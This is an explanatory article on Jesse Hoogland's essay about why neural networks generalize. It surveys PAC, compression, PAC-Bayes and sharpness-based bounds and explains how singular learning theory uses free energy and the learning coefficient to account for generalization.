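# Jesse Hoogland's "Generalization, from thermodynamics to statistical physics"

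## The essay and the problem it addresses

"Generalization, from thermodynamics to statistical physics" is a long technical essay about why neural networks perform well on data they did not see in training. Jesse Hoogland published it in late 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI systems safe. Hoogland is a co-founder and the executive director of Timaeus, which researches applications of Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT). In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast (*38.2*), Hoogland described SLT as a theory of Bayesian statistics that answers some of the questions about why networks generalize as well as they do.

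Learning theorists first tried to prove that anything a given network architecture could learn would carry over to new data, which cannot work for networks flexible enough to memorize noise. They then measured individual trained networks and obtained better guarantees, though still very loose ones. Hoogland proposes an intermediate approach, which is to study regions of similar networks. A Bayesian learner may favor different regions as data come in, and the region it favors is the one that best balances accuracy and simplicity, without that balance being imposed from outside. Hoogland thinks this more or less explains why networks *can* generalize. Which particular solutions they reach is a separate question, and the physics in the title is an analogy for the theory that might answer it.

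### From polemic to survey

The essay belongs to a sequence that began in a different tone. In February 2023, Hoogland (2023) announced six parts in the preface, *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*: the preface itself, an attack on empirical risk minimization (choosing the function with the lowest average error on the training data), one post each on approximation, generalization and optimization, and a closing case for SLT. The planned subtitle of the generalization post was "against PAC-learning", a reference to the "probably approximately correct" framework in which theorists state many of their guarantees. The sequence page, which has the same title as the preface, lists four posts, and this essay is the last. The optimization post and the closing case for SLT are not on the page, so the essay has to make a good part of that case itself.

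In a combative preface, Hoogland wrote that most results in deep learning theory are neither deep, nor about learning, nor theories. He accused learning theorists of competing over bounds that are uninformative about real systems, and held that generalization theory had "only two tricks", both limited. He wanted to discourage alignment researchers from wasting their time on the field, though he also sketched why a better theory might help them. He said he hoped readers would tell him where he was wrong.

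In response to the essay, Ege Erdil said that deep learning theories had mostly rationalized known facts, and asked for predictions made in advance. A commenter called interstice thought the case for scrapping the field was far too weak, since SLT could not yet predict non-trivial properties of real networks either. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet presented enough evidence, and told another reader that a "more technical and diplomatic version" would follow.

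The 2023 essay is much closer to that version. Most of it patiently surveys the bounds mocked in the preface, including PAC bounds, and it credits robustness-based techniques, which the preface called "oversold", with real improvements. But Hoogland still regards guarantees for whole architectures as useless for deep learning and still favours SLT.

In a comment on the sequence's second post, Pathak defended empirical risk minimization as an elegant solution to a precisely stated problem. If anything was confused, he argued, it was the statement of the problem, and theorists were working on that. Hoogland later conceded all of this. He said that the post was outdated and that he had been too eager to provoke, but that the generalization essay had "stood the test of time much better".

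### Training loss, population loss and the gap between them

A neural network computes a function $f_w$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction. The subscript $w$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *model class* is the set of all functions that one architecture can compute as its weights vary.

Suppose there are $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its correct answer, and a loss function $\ell$ that scores how far a prediction falls from that answer. The *training loss* is the average score on those examples:

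$$R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i).$$

(Hoogland's formula omits the factor $1/n$, although his text calls the quantity an average.) The *population loss* is the expected score on a fresh example from the distribution $q$ that produced the training data:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(f_w(x), y)\big].$$

Because nobody knows $q$, researchers can't compute $R(w)$ exactly, so they estimate it on test examples kept out of training. The *generalization gap* is the difference $R(w) - R_n(w)$, and Hoogland takes its absolute value. A classifier that makes no mistakes on its training images and gets 14% of new images wrong has a gap of 14 percentage points.

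A small gap means that a network's training score is a good guide to its performance on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) borrow the phrase "what you see is what you get" for this property in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical study of the same puzzle. A network with a small gap can still perform badly: one that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and new data, so its gap is close to zero.

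SLT also needs some Bayesian vocabulary. A Bayesian learner does not pick one setting of the weights. It starts from a *prior* $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over all settings, and uses the data $D_n$ to update it to a *posterior*:

$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{p(D_n \mid w)\,\varphi(w)}{p(D_n)}.$$

Here $p(D_n \mid w)$ is the probability the network with weights $w$ assigns to the data. If the loss is the negative log probability the network assigns to the correct answer, the posterior is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nR_n(w)}$. Weights with a low training loss gain probability at the expense of others, and this effect strengthens with more data.

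In practice, engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead, which adjusts a single setting of the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Hoogland connects the two approaches by treating a trained network as one draw from the distribution of final weights that different starting points and training schedules would give. How closely that distribution resembles a Bayesian posterior is a separate question, and much of the essay's relevance to real networks depends on the answer.

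All of these definitions use the same $q$ for old and new data. Hoogland sets aside out-of-distribution generalization, or performance on data from another source, at the start of the essay. In a later exchange, he confirmed that published SLT work covered only the same-distribution case. He also granted that, within that case, testing a model on held-out data more or less settles whether it generalizes. So the essay offers an explanation of something engineers can already measure. He wrote in the same exchange that he would most like to understand how a model's behaviour changes when the distribution does.

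### Networks that memorize random labels

The puzzle took its modern form from an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took standard image datasets and replaced every training label with a random one, so that a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck". This left no pattern linking images to labels for a network to learn. They then trained ordinary networks on the relabeled data with unchanged settings.

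They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. Inception and AlexNet are networks designed for image recognition, and the other two are plain stacks of fully connected layers. The figures below are percent accuracies with all explicit safeguards against overfitting turned off.

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
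|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

On random labels, the test scores are at chance, as they must be. Surprisingly, the networks memorized tens of thousands of these meaningless labels almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The ImageNet training score, the only one clearly short of perfect, was achieved without any retuning. Zhang and colleagues also tried partial corruption, in which each CIFAR-10 label had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose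 steadily towards 90%, because they were learning whatever signal remained and memorizing the rest.

Zhang and colleagues found that regularization, any device that steers training away from complicated solutions, usually did not stop networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, Inception V3 still fitted 87.81% of the random ImageNet labels. With dropout added, which switches off random parts of the network during training, it fitted 91.18%. On CIFAR-10, the Inception and fully connected networks fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay, but AlexNet failed to converge.

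When Inception V3 was trained on true labels without regularization, its accuracy on the ImageNet test images fell substantially, from 77.84% to 59.80%. But 59.80% is still about six hundred times better than guessing among a thousand classes. Regularization therefore improves generalization but is not the reason it happens.

These results did such damage because they showed how loose classical guarantees are for these networks. Under such a guarantee, with enough data, the gap will very probably stay below some number $\varepsilon$ for *every* function in the model class at once, whatever distribution the data come from. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, any function is wrong on 90% of new examples, so if its gap is below $\varepsilon$, its training error must be above $90\% - \varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues found training errors of about zero, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least about 90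 percentage points for these networks and this amount of data. Because the guarantee does not depend on the labels, the same $\varepsilon$ applies when they are correct. For the small Inception network, the guarantee therefore limits the error on new images only to about 90%, which is so far above the actual 14% or so that theorists call the guarantee *vacuous*.

Zhang and colleagues supported the experiment with a proof that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples that have $d$ input values each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that comes to roughly 102,000 weights, and the networks they tested on those images had between 1.2 and 1.7 million.

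Hoogland's summary presents the result as undermining proofs that an architecture is too limited to fit noise. A commenter who returned to the essay years later thought this missed what was new. Researchers in 2016 already knew from work in the late 1990s and early 2000s that networks were extremely expressive. They hoped that the architecture combined with SGD, weight decay or the smoothness of natural data would in practice reach only a modest set of functions, and that a uniform guarantee would hold for that smaller set. In the random-label runs, all of these were present and the networks still memorized noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues interpret the experiment the same way, reasoning that if the set of functions that training can reach were simple, training error on random labels would have been high. The correction strengthens Hoogland's case because it rules out the most natural defense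 of the classical approach.

As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the classical results remain true, but their conditions do not hold for these networks. The guarantees also cover the worst possible distribution, so a very flexible model class could still do well on the data people actually collect. Hoogland has since argued similarly that, for such expressive classes, generalization only makes sense relative to a particular data distribution. The same Inception network generalizes when trained on true labels but cannot when trained on random ones, so an explanation that leaves out the data cannot account for the difference.

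The essay dates the paper to 2018, but it appeared in November 2016 and won a best paper award at ICLR 2017, a major machine learning conference, as Hartford notes in a slide deck that shares the paper's title. A technical perspective in *Communications of the ACM*, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, credits the paper with the question that came to drive the theory of deep learning. Unease about flexible models is older than the paper. Another reader of the essay traced it to Leo Breiman's 2001 article on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling, written when the models that seemed too flexible were random forests and support vector machines.

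### Whole classes, single models and regions

Hoogland sorts the responses by what they measure. *Global* bounds cover the whole model class, so each is only as tight as the worst function allows, and in networks that can memorize noise, that function generalizes very badly.

*Local* bounds concern one trained network. The theorist slightly changes the training examples, or adds a little noise to the network's inputs or weights, and sees how much its behaviour shifts. Under suitable conditions, robustness to these changes implies a limit on the gap. Such bounds did better, but when Hoogland wrote, the best ones for MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, still allowed about ten times the error that good networks made.

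Hoogland calls the level in between *mesoscopic*, a term from physics. At this level, the theorist treats regions of weight space, called *model subclasses*, as single units and tracks how the posterior probability shifts among them as data arrive. Singular learning theory (SLT) gives each region a measure of complexity, the learning coefficient. For an idealized Bayesian learner with plenty of data, SLT predicts the expected error itself, whereas the other approaches give only an upper bound.

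Hoogland's categories overlap. He places compression arguments, which concern how much of a network can be removed without harming it, under local bounds and later under subclasses. He also says that the mesoscopic view is already implicit in work on flat minima and weight norms. He acknowledges that anyone can compute a class-wide measure over a smaller set of weights. His case for the mesoscopic view therefore depends on showing that regions have properties that neither a global measure restricted to a region nor an average of local measures would capture.

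## Bounds on whole model classes and measures of single models

### Counting the functions in a class

The class-wide guarantees described above are PAC bounds. They guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, every function's gap is below $\varepsilon$. The simplest case is a finite class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate.

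Fix one function before looking at any data. Its training loss is an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits how often the average strays from its expected value:

$$P\big(|R(w)-R_n(w)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Training picks its function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. The chance that at least one function strays is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, $2|\mathcal{F}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

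$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln 2|\mathcal{F}|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

Suppose the gap should stay under 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, so $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions, so a class of a million functions needs about 3,800. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, which would require about 4.4 billion examples. With MNIST's 60,000 examples, the formula gives a bound of about 1,360 percentage points, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100.

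If the weights can take any real value, the class is infinite and theorists need something other than a count. For yes-or-no classifiers they use the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, it contains a function that produces those labels, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways. They can't do this for any four points: if diagonally opposite corners of a square share a label, for example, no line separates the two labels. So the VC dimension of lines is three. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$. (Hoogland's formula divides by $\varepsilon$ instead, which is right only for functions that fit the training data perfectly.)

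Rademacher complexity measures more directly how well a class can fit noise. To compute it, we assign a random $+1$ or $-1$ to each training input, find the function in the class that best matches these signs, and average the quality of the match over many draws. For functions that output $\pm1$, the score is near 0 if the class cannot fit noise and 1 if it can match any pattern of signs.

Both measures fail for networks that can fit noise. Zhang and colleagues' two-layer network can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples, so its VC dimension is at least $n$, but the guarantee requires $n$ to be many times the VC dimension. The network's Rademacher complexity is 1, so the corresponding guarantee allows a gap of 100 percentage points.

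### Weighting functions by a prior

The derivation above gives every function an equal share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$, but nothing requires this. A theorist can choose a prior $P$ over functions before seeing the data and give each function $h$ the share $P(h)\,\delta$. The same argument then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$R(h)\le R_n(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

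Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses this bound to defend existing theory. The bound allows the class to contain functions that memorize noise, because giving a function a tiny prior probability loosens the guarantee only for that function. The prior doesn't have to describe how the network was trained, because a badly chosen prior makes the bound weak but still valid.

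A common choice of $P$ favours functions with short descriptions. If a file of $C$ bits is enough to reconstruct the network, then $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is at most $C\ln 2+2\ln C$. To compute the bound, one trains the network, measures its training loss, compresses the network and inserts the file size. On small datasets, the file must be very small to give a useful bound. With MNIST's 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 20 percentage points requires a file of at most about 6,900 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

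PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single function with a distribution $Q$ over weights, which may depend on the data. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version, which for losses between 0 and 1 reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}R(w)\le\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}R_n(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This holds for all $Q$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hoogland's general statement of PAC-Bayes has "less than $1-\delta$", a misprint that reverses the guarantee. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$ under $Q$, and measures how much $Q$ differs from the prior $P$. If $Q$ is the prior confined to a region that holds a thousandth of its probability, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. A large region of good weights therefore adds little to the bound, however many digits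 it would take to write down any one point in it. However, the guarantee covers the average loss of networks drawn from $Q$, which may differ from the loss of the network actually trained.

The prior must not depend on the data used in the bound, but theorists can split the training set, use the first part to find a good prior, and compute the bound on the second. $Q$ is then closer to the prior, although $n$ is smaller. Hoogland calls this a valid but "dirty trick", and he thinks it hints at a deeper idea, that generalization depends on how a distribution over weights changes as data arrive.

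Splitting the data also makes the method similar to ordinary testing on held-out examples, which raises the question of what a bound adds. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares PAC-Bayes guarantees with held-out ones for adaptors, small sets of extra weights that specialize a language model. A guarantee based on held-out data is identical for a thousand-bit adaptor and a million-bit one with the same held-out error, whereas the PAC-Bayes guarantees were tighter for the more compressed adaptors. Held-out data can certify that a model works, but explaining why it works requires connecting its performance to one of its properties, as a complexity bound does.

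### Compression bounds, from image classifiers to language models

When Hoogland wrote, the strongest of these bounds came from compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reports the first non-vacuous guarantees for networks of practical size, obtained by training and then compressing a network with a standard procedure. It calls them "far from tight" and estimates that a sharp bound would need compressed files about ten times smaller. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) improved the compression. Wilson cites its guarantee that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the corresponding ImageNet figure as 40.9%.

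Hoogland took his chart of existing bounds from the 2022 paper but reached nearly the opposite conclusion to its title, writing that there was "a lot of generalization left to explain". They disagree partly because he compares the bounds with the error of the best networks for the task, which is a harsher standard than the error of the network each bound covers. A limit of 16.6% is not far above the 14% or so that Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network actually got wrong, although that was a different network, and class-wide theory could only give a limit of about 90%. But the compression bounds cover compressed networks, which researchers often train in unusual ways to make the bound small.

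This restriction is much more serious for language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for them, counting each document as one example. Modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so the compressed model files had to be tiny, and the GPT-2 models that were small enough wrote ungrammatical text.

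Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, instead counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one by one. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. They used a related inequality for sequences, which compares each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, they needed much less compression, and rounding each weight in Meta's existing LLaMA2 models to two bits was enough. The bound on the share of next tokens the model gets wrong was 47.5% for the version with 7 billion weights and 58.3% for the version with 70 billion, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.

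These guarantees apply to the rounded models, and only to new continuations of contexts already in the data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still informative, since their estimate of it closely tracked how well GPT-2 models of different sizes did on other tasks.

In the LLaMA2 results, the largest model also has the weakest guarantee because its file is the biggest, even though larger language models usually predict text better. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies the Pythia family at checkpoints with about twenty training tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. It derives an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. Both this variation and the damage from rounding the weights shrink in larger models, so the bound improves with size.

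In an illustrative calculation by Finzi and colleagues, the gap is at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log loss). The training loss is about 2 nats, and a model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11. So the bound is far from vacuous, but they note that the gap observed in practice is extremely small. Their guarantee, too, is for an altered model, whose weights are rounded and whose predictions are mixed with a little uniform guessing.

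The best bounds so far for billion-parameter language models come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a network by a list of selections made during its training. A "student" model generates candidate training data from its own predictions, and a "teacher" trained on real text selects what the student learns from. Anyone who has the student's starting weights, update rule and random seed can rebuild the student from the list. The list is short when student and teacher mostly agree, however many weights the student has, and comes to about one bit per weight for language models trained at the best ratio of data to weights. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from rounding weights to 4 bits, even assuming that rounding doesn't worsen the model's predictions, and they tighten as models grow. They apply to the student, which is an approximate copy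 of the teacher.

Bazinet and colleagues get a guarantee for the original network by training a simpler surrogate that has a good bound, then using fresh unlabeled data to measure how often the two networks disagree. The original's error is at most the surrogate's bound plus an upper limit on the disagreement. They tested this on image classifiers and on language models that sort product reviews, including GPT-2. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* also claims guarantees for unmodified networks, but Bazinet and colleagues classify that type of bound as vacuous.

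Hoogland's verdict that bounds are "far too loose to explain large real-world models" is therefore out of date in its strongest form. Researchers can now prove informative bounds for models with billions of weights, but these bounds are still well above the observed loss and usually apply to a compressed or copied version of the model.

### Does generalization need new theory?

Wilson goes further and argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He agrees with Hoogland that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail, and he attributes this to their penalizing a class for everything it *could* fit, when what matters is which solutions the learner prefers. His main example is a polynomial of very high degree, trained with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. It returns a straight line when the data lie on one, but it can also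 fit pure noise. Neural networks looked mysterious because they behave this way too, yet people don't think polynomials need a new theory.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that any measure of generalization must take different values for true and random labels. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds pass this test. Wilson cites a 2017 experiment by Dziugaite and Roy in which a PAC-Bayes bound was non-vacuous for networks trained on real MNIST labels but vacuous for those trained on noisy labels.

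This is a good answer to the claim that no existing theory could accommodate the random-label experiment. It explains less completely why trained networks generalize, because it leaves open why they end up compressible. Wilson suggests that solutions which generalize occupy far more of the weight space than solutions which overfit. He cites work in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low and got networks that generalized competitively with those trained by SGD. He calls the stronger bias of larger models toward simple solutions a "fascinating open question". Finzi and colleagues likewise say that their analysis shows that language models have low complexity but doesn't explain why. Hoogland has a narrower complaint about compression bounds. He thinks researchers choose their compressed families in an ad hoc way and so miss much of the redundancy in a network.

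### Margins, stability and flat minima

Other local measures directly quantify a trained network's robustness. Margin theory is about robustness to changes in the inputs. The margin is the smallest distance from a training example to the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, explicitly maximize it. The margin is intractable to compute in deep networks, and Hoogland doubts that a larger margin means better generalization when boundaries are complicated. He acknowledges that the theory has had some success on simple, structured data.

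Algorithmic stability, due to Bousquet and Elisseeff, considers changes to the training set. If removing any one example changes the loss on any input by at most $\beta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

$$2\beta+(4n\beta+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 60,000 examples, $\beta=1/n$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound comes to about 3 percentage points. But $\beta$ is a worst case, and a network that has memorized a wrongly labeled picture will probably label it differently once that picture is removed from the training data. That would put $\beta$ near 1 and make the bound useless.

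Flat minima, the most studied idea of this kind, concern changes to the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe. Suppose a weight lies between 0 and 1. If any value in an interval of width 1/8 works equally well, three bits are enough to specify the weight, whereas an interval of width 1/1,024 needs ten. A shorter description means a simpler function, which should generalize better. Keskar and colleagues supplied evidence in 2016 when they found that networks trained with large batches of examples at each step did worse on new data, and that the drop correlated with the sharpness of their minima.

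Dinh and colleagues soon pointed out that sharpness depends on how a function is written down. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes $uvx$ and is trained on the single example $x=1$, $y=1$ with loss $(uv-1)^2$. The settings $(u,v)=(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ give the same function and zero loss. Adding 0.1 to $v$ raises the loss to 0.01 at the first setting and to 1 at the second. The largest curvature at a minimum is $2(u^2+v^2)$, which is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. So a solution that generalizes well can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions.

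The reverse doesn't follow, since no rescaling in this example brings the curvature below 4. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) examines whether there are bad solutions that no such symmetry can turn into the flattest ones.

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes the problem by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Increase $v$ by 10% at either setting above and the loss is 0.01 both times. It correlated well with generalization on small image datasets. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, then tested it on larger and more modern networks:

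- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, sharpness did not identify the best ImageNet classifiers. On images of other kinds, such as sketches, the flatter networks consistently did worse.
- They also compared 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. On one harder test the copies' errors ranged from 45% to 95%, but the rank correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

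To check whether scale or architecture was the cause, they trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness predicted test error well among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, but not across these groups or among transformers. Sharpness often correlated with the learning rate instead. Hoogland relies on this study when he dismisses sharpness, and adds his own objection that the minima of neural networks are not bowl-shaped.

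*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports a strong link between flatness and small generalization gaps in networks trained without regularization. The link disappeared with data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization. Sharpness-aware minimization is designed to find flat minima, but its benefits often came with increased sharpness.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, were more successful. They paired sharpness with a second measure, such as the overall size of the weights or of the network's outputs. They took pairs of networks in which one was lower on both measures and counted how often that one had the larger gap. For a ResNet18 without batch normalization, with weight size as the second measure, this happened in 49.5% of cases when they measured sharpness as the curvature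 exactly at the minimum, which is about chance. It fell to 3.4% when they used the average rise in loss under large random changes, typically about half the size of each weight. Output size was the more reliable second measure when they pooled different architectures and datasets. No combination worked well for one architecture, a WideResNet without batch normalization, where at least 27.7% of pairs were in the wrong order.

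The improvement from looking further from the point supports Hoogland's suspicion that curvature at a single point is the wrong thing to measure, although Cheng and colleagues did not test SLT's alternative.

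## Free energy and the learning coefficient

In SLT, the complexity of a solution depends on the volume of nearby weights with almost as low a loss, and on how fast that volume shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. Curvature captures this only when the minimum is shaped like a bowl.

### Measuring complexity by volume

Two models each have two weights, $a$ and $b$, between −1 and 1. The first has loss $a^2+b^2$, which is zero only at the origin. The second has loss $a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its best settings form a cross. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the second as a minimal example of a singular model. The table gives the share of all settings whose loss is below a threshold.

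| Loss below | Share for $a^2+b^2$ | Share for $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Each time the threshold falls by a factor of 100, the bowl's share also falls by 100, but the cross's share falls by only 6 or 7. If the loss is real-analytic (near every point it equals its own Taylor series) and the prior is smooth and positive, the volume of weights within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss always behaves like

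$$v(\varepsilon)\sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}$$

as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and $m$ is its multiplicity. The bowl has $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$. The cross's share is exactly $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$, so it has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. A bowl in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda=d/2$, so $2\lambda$ is a kind of effective number of weights. The cross has two weights but, apart from the logarithm, behaves like a model with one.

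Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ by hand for a large network, so researchers estimate it. As Levine explains, they flatten the posterior by raising the likelihood to the power $1/\log n$, then draw weights from it and measure how far the total training loss is above its minimum. That excess is about $\lambda\log n$. In practice they draw the weights by running noisy gradient descent from a trained network, which gives the *local* learning coefficient of that solution.

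### The free energy formula

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, averaged over its prior:

$$F_n=-\log p(D_n)=-\log\int p(D_n\mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

It also equals the total log loss of a Bayesian learner who predicts the examples one at a time, each from those before it. Watanabe's central theorem describes how it grows:

$$F_n= nR_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

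where $w^*$ is an optimal setting of the weights and $O_p(1)$ stands for terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows.

The formula follows from the volumes above. If the loss of some weights exceeds the lowest loss by $\varepsilon$, their likelihood is about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ times that of the best weights, so only weights whose loss is within roughly $1/n$ of the lowest contribute much to the integral. Their prior volume is about $c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Multiplying this volume by the likelihood of the best weights, $e^{-nR_n(w^*)}$, and taking minus the logarithm gives the first three terms.

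The first term is the total training loss at the best weights, and it grows in proportion to $n$. The second accounts for how precisely those weights must be located. For a bowl-shaped loss, it is $\frac d2\log n$, the penalty for extra parameters in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. The third term is subtracted and is small. With a million examples, $\log n$ is 13.8 and $\log\log n$ is only 2.6. The bounded remainder contains random variation in the data and the influence of the prior. A prior that penalizes large weights affects this remainder, which is why Hoogland thinks the size of a network's weights matters less than $\lambda$.

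The learning coefficient is the smallest RLCT among the best solutions, not the "maximal" one, as Hoogland writes. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ is far larger than $\varepsilon$, so the points with the smallest local coefficient account for nearly all of the near-optimal volume. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, accordingly defines $\lambda$ as this smallest coefficient, and $m$ as the largest multiplicity among the points that attain it. Hoogland also gives the $\log\log n$ term a plus sign in his formula for a single region. It should be negative there too, because a higher multiplicity means more near-optimal weights and so a lower free energy.

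### How the posterior chooses between regions

Restricting the integral to one region of weight space gives that region's free energy, $F$. The region's posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so the region with the lowest free energy has almost all of the probability. Statisticians have long compared separate models by free energy, and Hoogland points out that the same comparison applies to regions within a single Bayesian neural network. He calls this internal model selection. In a regular model, where every optimum is bowl-shaped, $\lambda$ is the same everywhere and only the loss matters. But $\lambda$ varies between regions of a singular model, so a region that fits worse can still have lower free energy if it is simpler, meaning that its $\lambda$ is smaller.

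Suppose a complex region reaches a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its $\lambda$ is higher by 20. Ignoring the smaller terms, the simple region has the lower free energy as long as

$$0.01\,n<20\log n,$$

which holds until $n$ is about 19,800. The switch is abrupt. With 19,000 examples the simple region is about 1,100 times as probable as the complex one, and with 21,000 the complex region is about 57,000 times as probable as the simple one.

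This also strengthens Hoogland's case for studying regions. The free energy of a region measures how likely the learner is to end up there, which the region's VC dimension does not. Its leading terms depend only on the lowest loss in the region and on the most singular points that attain that loss. These points occupy no volume, but they can determine how a network's neighbourhood gains or loses probability even when the network is some distance from them.

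### Predicted error, and how it differs from a bound

The learning coefficient also predicts performance on new data. A Bayesian learner can predict by averaging over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Its expected loss then exceeds the best achievable loss by about $\lambda/n$. In Gibbs prediction, which is closer to using a single trained network, the learner instead uses one setting of the weights drawn from the posterior, and the expected excess is about $(\lambda+\nu)/n$. The *singular fluctuation* $\nu$ measures how much the log probability of the training examples varies between draws. It is half the expected sum, over those examples, of the posterior variance of the log probability. With $\lambda=50$, $\nu=30$ and 10,000 examples, the expected excess is 0.005 nats for Bayesian averaging and 0.008 nats for Gibbs prediction.

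Watanabe's result gives the error itself, so it can distinguish two solutions that have the same PAC bound. But it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network, because it is an average over datasets and its remainder has no general bound at a given $n$. The remainder is only known to vanish relative to $1/n$ as $n$ grows.

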